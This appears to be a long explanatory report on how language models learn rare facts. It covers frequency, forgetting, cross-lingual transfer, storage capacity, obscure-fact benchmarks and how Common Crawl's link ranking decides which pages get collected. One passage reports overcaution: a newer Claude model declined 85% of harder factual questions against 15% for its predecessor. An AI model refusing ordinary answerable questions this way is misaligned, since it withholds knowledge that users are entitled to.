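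These figures are rough. If the text slope were 0.072 instead of 0.080, the answer would rise from 630 to about 1,300. The number of works on a topic is also a crude stand-in for training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect, and a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. This was not an experiment, and newer models tend to have both more parameters and better data, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from data. All the references were in English, and scholarly references may be unusually common in training data.

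Even so, the logarithm provides the clearest numerical argument for rare text. A tenfold increase in text requires 288 more papers on preventing rural school dropout, but 11 million more on climate change. If both increases raise quality by a similar amount, each added paper on school dropout improves quality on its topic tens of thousands of times as much as each added paper on climate change does.

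The curve also implies that this advantage grows with the model. Going from 100 works to 1,000 raises the predicted quality by 0.03 for a model with 10 billion parameters and by 0.11 for one with 400 billion. Going from a million works to ten million raises it by 0.10 for the smaller model and by 0.06 for the larger one, whose predicted quality is already high. This is the pattern that the claim about rare text describes, but it follows from the choice of an S-shaped curve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with that shape but don't rule out others.

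The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout, although their published constants give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that BLOOM would need between 10^15 and 10^18 parameters to do well on quiz questions about rare facts. The tests differ, but the newer estimate is at least twenty times smaller than the low end of the older one.

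When the smallest models guessed at references, they repeated themselves. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. One model with 8 billion parameters used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The typical paper that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

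*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found a similar relationship in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using 100 computer science references. Accuracy began to rise at about 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200, where the model reproduced records almost word for word. It recalled titles and first authors at lower citation counts than venues and page numbers. A model can therefore learn part of a rare fact, which can mislead users because a real title with an invented journal looks more convincing than a wholly invented reference.

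### Timing and forgetting

Frequency doesn't fully explain which facts a model ends up knowing. Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention of a person, place or thing in their Wikipedia corpus, including indirect ones such as "the team", so they could look up which facts had appeared in the training text between any two checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training. They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and recorded which facts it had gained and lost since the previous test.

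The model was most likely to gain facts that appeared often, but also most likely to lose them. It lost about 5% of facts with more than a thousand mentions in an interval, and gained about 8% of facts with one to ten mentions. Some of those gains are probably lucky guesses, since the researchers counted a fact as learned if the model answered a single question about it correctly, and some questions, such as a person's religion, have few plausible answers.

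The model gained the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though its parameters were changing least by then. The best period varied with the kind of fact, and came earlier for religions than for countries. Gottesman and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One plausible reason for the late peak is that the model had less time to forget facts learned near the end.

*Hubble* (2025) tests timing more cleanly because its researchers chose when to insert the text. They put each passage into the training data 256 times. Recall rose during the insertions, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. Models recalled the passages better when the insertions came late in training than when they came early. A developer could therefore help a model retain a rare collection by placing it near the end of training, without adding more text, though the passages in this test were far from rare after 256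 insertions.

The wording of a mention matters too. For facts with more than ten mentions, the LMEnt model did better when the corpus named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or a description. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B's accuracy rose both with how often the corpus mentioned a thing and with how often it used the name in the question. A village whose mentions are split between two spellings is therefore in effect rarer than its total count suggests.

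### Languages with little text

Badhe and colleagues list four kinds of long-tail knowledge: low-resource languages (those with little digital text), local culture, specialist fields, and very recent or long-past events. A fact can be common in English and almost absent in Greek. That difference would matter little if models carried facts freely between languages, and text in small languages would then be useful mainly for teaching the language itself.

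Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested how a fact's frequency affects recall in OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English. They asked it about the same 1,197 facts in twelve languages and, for each language, counted the training documents that mentioned a fact's subject and answer together. Across all the languages, the chance of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the count, with a correlation of 0.93. The count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed was 108 documents for English, 483 for Greek and 3,485 for Arabic.

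The model still recalled many facts that fell below these thresholds: 190 in Greek, 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of them to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations were closer to the English versions for these questions than for the rare facts it missed. The recalled facts were mostly about named things, such as which continent a country is on. Such questions have few possible answers, so guessing may account for some of the apparent transfer.

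Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a fictional company sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages and measured how much a mention in one language improved answers in the other. In a model with 360 million parameters, a mention in the other language helped 0.9% as much as one in the same language for English and Arabic, and 1.9% as much for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

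The main obstacle was that the languages used different tokens. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens, facts stated in one copy did not carry over to the other at all. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, so that the two languages shared tokens, raised the value of a foreign-language mention to as much as 12.6%.

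These low rates are compatible with Liu and colleagues' observation that some facts cross between languages. If a fact appears in 10,000 English documents and each is worth 5.9% of a Greek one, the English text is equivalent to about 590 Greek documents, which is above the threshold of 483. A fact that appears in 100 English documents gets the equivalent of about 6. The calculation overstates the effect of later mentions by treating every mention as equally useful. Still, it suggests that speakers of small languages benefit from English text about world capitals and famous people, but gain almost nothing on local matters that English pages rarely mention, so text about those matters in the local language has few substitutes.

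### Facts that appear once

Theory links singletons to a minimum rate of error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts like birthdays that no pattern can predict. They define the singleton rate, *sr*, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*, the total number of training examples. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that, with at least 99% probability:

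error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training data. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so *sr* is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If *δ* is close to zero, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong when the questions follow the same distribution as the training data. With a million statements and the same 20% share, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls below 8%, so the theorem gives a strong bound only for large collections.

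The errors in the proof come from facts that the corpus never states, not from facts it states only once (singletons). The proof links the two through Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is close to the chance that the next thing drawn will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain, and the model can only guess at those. A model that memorised every singleton would face the same bound. Real models also miss many of the singletons, so they should do worse.

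A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know", which later training can encourage. The bound also doesn't cover facts that a model could work out from others. It grew out of an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version can stop guaranteeing any errors once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of facts missing from it, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those facts are.

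Turing's estimate supports collecting obscure pages, because a high singleton rate means that many more facts are still missing. The learning experiments weaken this case. The facts a model lacks are mostly ones that few pages state, so a page about one of them has the most to add, but the model also learns least from such a page. The radio collector's page might fill a gap in the corpus and still leave the model unable to name the capacitor.

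Training repeatedly on the same page doesn't reliably teach a model the facts on it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training finished models on documents about particular places and people. Prediction error on the documents fell steadily, but the models gained little knowledge of things that had been rare in the original corpus, and never learned some of them. When the researchers trained one small model for 100 passes, its recall peaked after three to five and then collapsed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) had more success by stating each fact in many different forms, which let a model apply facts that it could otherwise only recite. With that method, somebody has to write most of the text that teaches the fact.

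## How much the largest models already know and can store

Counting documents helps predict which facts a model will miss, but asking the largest models obscure questions is a more direct test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 such questions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and about a hundred open models released up to June 2026.

The project grew out of a question about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a Linux club at Li's university. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, had asked new models the question for three years. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years.

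### Seven tiers of obscurity

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its suggestions were easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for, because a model can't write questions about facts it lacks. Another 557 questions came from Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Li added the other 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test.

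Li sorted the questions into tiers of difficulty using six reference models. The first four are Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 7.6, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The fifth is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A question is in the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. Questions that all six got wrong went into the seventh tier. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidates that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. A question's tier can still depend on one model's slip. The date of the Battle of Hastings is in the third tier, so the 7.6-billion-parameter model must have got it wrong.

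Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Naming a researcher's field without supporting detail earns half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions, so the published scores are based on the remaining 1,311.

The table shows four models' scores and an example from each tier. The first three models have 8 billion, 70 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the fourth, GPT-5.5.

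| Tier | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V4 Pro (reasoning mode) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 30% | 84% | 95% |
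| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 10% | 46% | 67% |
| 7 | Where the Bolshaya Khopa river flows | 1% | 6% | 18% | 20% |

Common knowledge looks saturated. Half of all 201 models score above 98% on the first two tiers, and training a frontier model on more text about these facts can't raise a score that is already 100%. But the best models have also learned much of what most people would call the long tail. Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 91% of the questions in the fifth tier, which includes the founding dates of small towns. The strongest models miss a large share of the questions only in the sixth tier.

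The best models score 22% to 28% on the seventh tier, but this is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scores 18%, almost the same as GPT-5.5. It can't plausibly know that many facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed, so its score must come mostly from lucky guesses and half points. Some questions are easy to guess, such as which country a mountain is in. Li acknowledges the guessing and says nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. Claude Fable 5's 20% is more convincing because the model answered only another 20% wrong and declined about half of the questions, while GPT-5.5 answered 72% wrong. Guessing matters much less in the sixth tier, where SmolLM2-360M scores 8%.

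Models also lack some facts about well-known things. Li grouped the Wikidata questions by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject. For subjects with sixteen or more, the models identified the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For those with five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Few of the texts that name a famous bridge also give the year it opened. The founding years of towns were especially hard because the date is often in a single history section. The founding years of journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, which Li attributes to the dates and titles in citations. A developer who looks only for obscure subjects would therefore miss pages that contain rare facts about popular ones.

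### Larger models know more, but newer ones don't

Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the overall score, and size alone explained 91% of the variation. The gain was about 30 points in the fourth tier but only 2 in the seventh. Smith and colleagues found the same kind of logarithmic relationship for scholarly references.

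Newer models do better on many tests than older ones of the same size, and Li then asked whether they also know more. Under a proposed rule called the densing law, the model size needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.3 points a month. In 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, a year of progress would raise scores only about as much as making a model 1.8 times larger, whereas the densing law implies a gain equal to making it nearly 11 times larger.

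Li made the same calculation for four established tests, using scores that the developers had published.

| Test | Content | Open models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's probes | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 points |
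| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

A model that stayed the same size would have gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about one point a year on Li's probes. The difference between the gains in reasoning and recall is too large to be easily explained by developers choosing which scores to publish or by the small SimpleQA sample of ten models.

According to Li, a model can learn one method and use it on thousands of problems, but it has to store each arbitrary fact separately. If an institution was founded sometime between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible years, and specifying one takes about 9 bits, or the answers to about nine yes-or-no questions. Extra reasoning before answering can't supply those bits if the model hasn't stored them. Li tested 30 models with and without extra reasoning, which raised the score by 2.3 points on average but gave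 no benefit in the seventh tier.

Another explanation also fits. Developers train on much the same web, and Kandpal and colleagues found that facts scarce in one corpus are usually scarce in others. If newer corpora contain hardly any more mentions of obscure facts, scores at a fixed model size would stay flat for lack of text, and a developer who found more text mentioning such facts could beat the trend.

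Some models score well above or below what the fitted line predicts for their size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores 74.8%, which the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. It also beats the older DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and scores 68.8%. Hermes 3, with 405 billion, scores only as well as a typical model with 22 billion. Li attributes these differences to later training, refusals and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

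### How far to trust the scores

Refusals hide some knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li treats the scores of cautious models as lower bounds, but concedes that the answers don't show whether the newer model still has the facts. A developer who bought text to fill such a gap might be paying for facts the model already stores.

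Refusals probably don't explain the flat trend over time. The first version of Li's paper subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which favours cautious models, and found a change of −0.10 points a month. The revised version dropped the penalty, which favours models that guess, and found a change of +0.13.

Using models to set the tiers also inflates some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% on the sixth tier because its own correct answers decided what went into that tier, and its smaller relative Gemini 3 Flash scores 80%. Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the comparison of frontier models. Scores on the middle tiers rise with model size partly because models of increasing size defined those tiers, but Llama and DeepSeek models, which were not used to set the tiers, show the same order. Li also refitted the line 93 times, leaving out a different open model each time, and it predicted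 the missing models almost as well.

The most publicised results, Li's estimates for models of undisclosed size, were the least reliable. Li used the fitted line in reverse to estimate parameter counts from scores, and the first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

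Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The one outside figure available for comparison is Elon Musk's statement that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, reported by Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models. Li's estimate for Grok 4 is 2 trillion, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion.

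Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and confirmed the findings that matter for rare text, which are that scores rise with model size and that newer open models know no more than older ones of the same size. They checked the second finding by adjusting separately for each developer and each model family, and by leaving out the open reference models.

The questions cover a narrow range. Questions about computer scientists make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, and the rest come from Wikidata. These facts are all in public databases already, so the test provides little evidence about practical knowledge like the radio collector's, which no database records.

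### Factual scores in late 2026

Li's tests don't cover the models released in the autumn of 2026. For those, the best evidence is a test by Artificial Analysis, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. The hallucination rate measures guessing. It is the share of questions the model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

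The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of the 40 models tested answered more of these questions correctly than incorrectly, and that the leader had a net score of 13. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 67, with 79% of answers correct. The newer test is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions in October that too many models could answer.

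An accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 imply that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. For two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that rate was only 4%. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A low hallucination rate shows that a model recognises the gaps in its knowledge, but it isn't evidence that the model has few of them.

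Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Developers don't publish the sizes of most leading models, so the rise could come from more parameters, better text or longer reasoning. The rise still suggests that developers could get many more facts into their models within a year, from whatever text they had.

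### How much a parameter can store

Whether rare text can add much to a model depends partly on how much information the model can store. The two best-known measurements of this capacity use made-up data, so that the researchers know exactly how much information there is to store.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people. Each had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. The employer determined the place of work, so specifying one person's details takes log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263), or about 47 bits.

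They turned the details into short English biographies, trained models of many sizes on them, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model had to store to reach its accuracy. The total levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold about 200 million bits, enough for the details of 4 million people. With some further training, the models could also answer questions about these facts, so this was more than word-for-word recall.

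Storing 2 bits per parameter required training on each fact about a thousand times, usually in varied wording. With a hundred repetitions, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The model's design made little difference to the limit. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits of memory after training did not lower the limit, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, in which no token helps to predict the next. A model can predict such data better than chance only by memorising it, so the improvement in prediction, measured in bits, equals the amount stored. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, and the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter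 on average.

The higher figure is compatible with the lower one because Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped a model reproduce its training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that the model could retrieve when given a person's name. The lower figure is the better guide to how many facts a model could usefully hold.

### What a trillion parameters could hold

A trillion parameters hold 250 gigabytes at 2 bits each, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. The table converts four estimates into numbers of invented biographies. Its last row uses an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with each token of useful text. The junk cut the storage of facts seen a hundred times by a factor of 20.

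| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Biographies in a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, memorised exactly | 3.6 | 77 billion |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 43 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times, no junk | 1 | 21 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times, mixed with junk | 0.05 | 1.1 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That is less than 1% of the 2 trillion bits in the second row and less than 28% of the 50 billion in the last. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answers fewer than half of Li's sixth-tier questions, all of which concern facts in public databases. If the 14 billion figure is anywhere near right, lack of space is a poor explanation for these gaps, and too few mentions in the training data is a better one.

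Other estimates suggest that models have less spare capacity. Li cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data. A model must also store grammar, many languages, programming and methods of reasoning, and no one has measured how much of its capacity each one uses.

Training text contains far more information than any model can store. Microsoft trained its trillion-parameter model on about 30 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store one bit for every 15 tokens, or an average of 1.3 bits for a 20-token sentence, while an invented birth date needs 16 bits. A model therefore can't store most of what a corpus says about particular people and places, unless the same statement recurs often enough for its copies' combined share of storage to hold it.

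Morris and colleagues saw a related change when they trained models on real text instead of random data. The models memorised individual passages while the dataset was small, but once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of it and learned more general patterns. Adding text past that point reduces the average amount a model retains per document, whether the new text is common or rare.

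If storage is the limit, a developer who adds rare text must either build a larger model or accept that the model will store less of something else. By Li's fitted line, doubling the number of parameters adds about 5 points to the score on obscure facts. If the limit is that the training text mentions these facts too few times, a larger model would still help, but so would text that states the missing facts several more times. Some models score above Li's line, which suggests that many models still have room to learn more.

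In the junk experiment, storage also fell most for the facts repeated least. Without junk, storage was 1 bit per parameter for facts seen 100 times. With junk, it was 0.05 bits for facts seen 100 times, about 0.33 for those seen 300 times and about 0.77 for those seen 1,000 times. A developer who adds a huge crawl of obscure pages to catch a few useful ones may therefore reduce how much the model stores of the rare facts already in the corpus.

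Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold just by putting a special token in front of every useful passage, which taught the model to give marked text priority. They suggest that a web address at the start of each page would work the same way. This would probably help a large, reliable site more than the radio collector's, since a model needs many pages from one address to learn to give that address priority.

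## How web links affect what is collected, and what little-linked sites teach

A model can learn from the radio collector's page only if a crawler downloads it. Crawlers find most pages by following links, and because they can't download everything, they usually prioritize well-connected sites. If they miss many little-linked sites, those sites might hold facts that existing corpora lack. Only one experiment has directly tested whether such pages would improve a model.

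### How a crawler finds pages

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, called seeds. It downloads those pages and queues any new addresses they link to. It then scores the queued addresses, downloads the highest-scoring pages, queues the new links on them, and repeats until it has collected a set number of pages. The queue grows much faster than the crawler can empty it, so the scores largely determine which pages it collects.

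The radio page's address enters the crawler's queue only if another page links to it. If one hobby site does, the address enters once the crawler has reached that site, which probably has few incoming links itself. The address then competes with those of much better-known sites, and the crawl may end before the crawler fetches the page.

Site owners can get around this by publishing a sitemap, a file that lists a site's own pages. Replying to the mailing-list question *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawler visited more than 30 million. Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, added that Nagel used a sample of the sitemap links, and only for domains the crawler already ranked as important. A sitemap would therefore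 have done little for the radio collector.

People can also submit addresses by hand. Common Crawl says on its website that since December 2024 it has invited speakers of languages other than English to add sites to a public list. This helps with languages that have little text online, but it depends on volunteers who know the sites.

### Harmonic centrality

Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl got most of its new addresses from lists donated by other organisations, notably the search engine blekko. The donations dwindled, and automatically following links brought in a lot of spam. According to staff interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl then began to rank domains by harmonic centrality because it considered this better than the alternatives at avoiding spam.

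The harmonic centrality of a site *v* is

H(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*)

The sum runs over every other site *u*, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the fewest links a reader must follow to get from *u* to *v*. A site one link away adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *v* adds nothing.

Suppose the web has only five sites: an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a radio club, a parts shop and the collector's site. The encyclopedia and the newspaper link to each other. The club links to the encyclopedia and the shop. The shop and the collector's site link to the club, and no site links to the collector's.

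- The encyclopedia scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3. The newspaper and the club are one link away from it, and the shop and the collector are two.
- The newspaper scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2.17.
- The club scores 1 + 1 = 2, from the shop and the collector. The other two sites have no route to it.
- The shop scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.
- The collector scores 0.

The newspaper scores higher than the club, even though it has one incoming link and the club has two, because its link comes from the best-connected site. If the newspaper ran a story about old receivers and linked to the collector, the collector's score would rise from 0 to 2.08. In a post for people who try to make websites more visible, Common Crawl (2026) says that on the real web, too, one link from a site near the core may do more than dozens from isolated sites.

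According to the Mozilla Foundation, each Common Crawl crawl in 2023 started from a database of about 25 billion known addresses. For each address, the crawler took the domain's score and added or subtracted points depending on when it had last fetched the address, which favoured pages it had never visited or had not visited for some time. It then set the threshold to select the planned number of addresses, three to five billion. A domain's score also determined how many of its pages the crawler could take.

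About half of each crawl consisted of addresses that Common Crawl had fetched before. Top domains such as Wikipedia appeared in every crawl, while low-scoring domains appeared in some but not others. Common Crawl never copies a whole site, not even Wikipedia, so an article about an obscure village can be missing from a crawl even though it is on one of the most central sites on the web. These gaps matter more for other large sites with many obscure pages, because developers often add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data.

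No one has shown that this ranking finds the most useful pages. In the 2022 discussion, Lindahl wanted an independent measure of how well the method worked. Nagel agreed. Nagel had compared the ranks with other public rankings of sites but couldn't say which was better. Those rankings covered only the top million sites, too few to guide a crawler that visits tens of millions.

### Whether a missed page stays missing

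According to Common Crawl's post, higher-scoring sites are crawled more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and make up more of the training data. But appearing in more archives adds less training data than this suggests, because developers combine many monthly crawls and then deduplicate them, which removes repeat captures of an unchanged page. A popular site's share of the data therefore grows mainly when more of its different pages are archived.

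Common Crawl may also have a page that is missing from its latest crawl. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely do. The radio collector's page may not have changed since 2006, so the crawler would rarely return after copying it. That copy stays in an older archive, where a developer who uses several years of crawls would find it.

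For low-scoring sites that the crawler has never fetched, the chance of being collected depends on how similar the monthly crawls are. Suppose a developer combines 60 of them. A site with an independent 10% chance of appearing in each crawl would have a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once. If its chance in each crawl were 1%, that figure would be 45%. But three Common Crawl engineers found that a model which treats every domain alike didn't fit the crawls from 2020 to 2025. They got a better fit by assuming a core of domains that persists from crawl to crawl and a changing outer shell, and even the domains in the shell seemed to differ from one another. Some domains may therefore be missing from crawl after crawl for the same reason, in which case adding more archives would help less than the calculation implies.

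### Common Crawl's web graph in 2026

Common Crawl publishes a map of the links it finds between hosts, which are names such as en.wikipedia.org. A single organisation may run several hosts. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) covers 240.4 million hosts and 3.7 billion links between them.

About 178 million of those hosts, or 74%, are "dangling", meaning that the graph contains no links from them to other hosts. Common Crawl knows of some only through links on other pages and hasn't crawled them. Others returned only errors or don't link to other hosts. Common Crawl doesn't say how many fall into each group, so 74% is an upper limit on the share of known hosts it hadn't reached. Only 36.1 million hosts, or 15%, belong to the largest group in which a reader could get from any host to any other by following links.

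A single crawl visits a small share of the hosts in this graph. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or about 53 pages per host. The graph for June to August lists 235.0 million hosts, so the August crawl reached about one in six of them. About a third of its pages, 0.7 billion, were at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. The graph includes uncrawled hosts only if crawled pages link to them, so it leaves out sites like the radio collector's unless Common Crawl has crawled them.

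The graph can change a lot even when the web changes little. According to Common Crawl's announcements, the graph released in January 2026 had 279.4 million hosts and 13.4 billion links, while the one released in August had 16% fewer hosts and 77% fewer links. The monthly crawls stayed close to two billion pages throughout. Website owners can't have removed three quarters of the web's links in seven months, so most of the fall probably comes from changes in what Common Crawl collected or counted. A site's centrality score therefore depends partly on the crawl used to calculate it.

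These priorities have shaped many models. The Mozilla Foundation found that at least 30 of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), the web edition of the Mozilla report, quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who called the archive "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist. The largest developers also run their own crawlers. Microsoft's crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages was more than 500 times the size of one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls, so Common Crawl may miss many obscure pages that a frontier developer already has.

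### Ranking pages by training value instead of links

Developers often discard more than 90% of the pages in a crawl because a quality filter scores them too low. They normally apply this kind of filter after crawling, but *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) tested a crawler that used one during the crawl. It scored every newly found page and then followed the links on the highest-scoring pages.

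The researchers simulated the crawl on a stored collection of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and had to supply 20 million pages for training. One baseline crawler visited the pages with the most incoming links first, as a stand-in for the link-based measures that real crawlers use. Another chose at random from the pages it had found. The baselines could also collect twice as many pages and keep the half that the quality filter scored highest.

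The researchers then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection and gave it 23 tests. In the table, a score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

| How the crawler chose pages | Pages collected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 20 million | 0.156 |
| At random | 20 million | 0.175 |
| Most incoming links first, best half kept | 40 million | 0.187 |
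| At random, best half kept | 40 million | 0.196 |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 0.213 |
| No crawl: sample of the best 10% of all 900 million | – | 0.224 |

Craw4LLM came within 5% of the result from choosing among all 900 million pages. Yu and colleagues estimated that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, which needed 21% as many. The 96 million is an extrapolation, because their largest link-based crawl was four times the size of the training set and still fell short. But Craw4LLM has to download a page before it can score it, and counting every page it downloaded, the figure is 48%.

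The result more relevant to rare text is that the model trained on the most-linked pages did worse than the one trained on random pages, with or without the filter. On the tests of world knowledge it scored 0.167, compared with 0.193 for random pages and 0.249 for Craw4LLM. Yu and colleagues also found that a page's number of incoming links was a poor predictor of its quality score. A crawler that favours popular pages therefore seems to gather somewhat less useful training data, at least on this collection.

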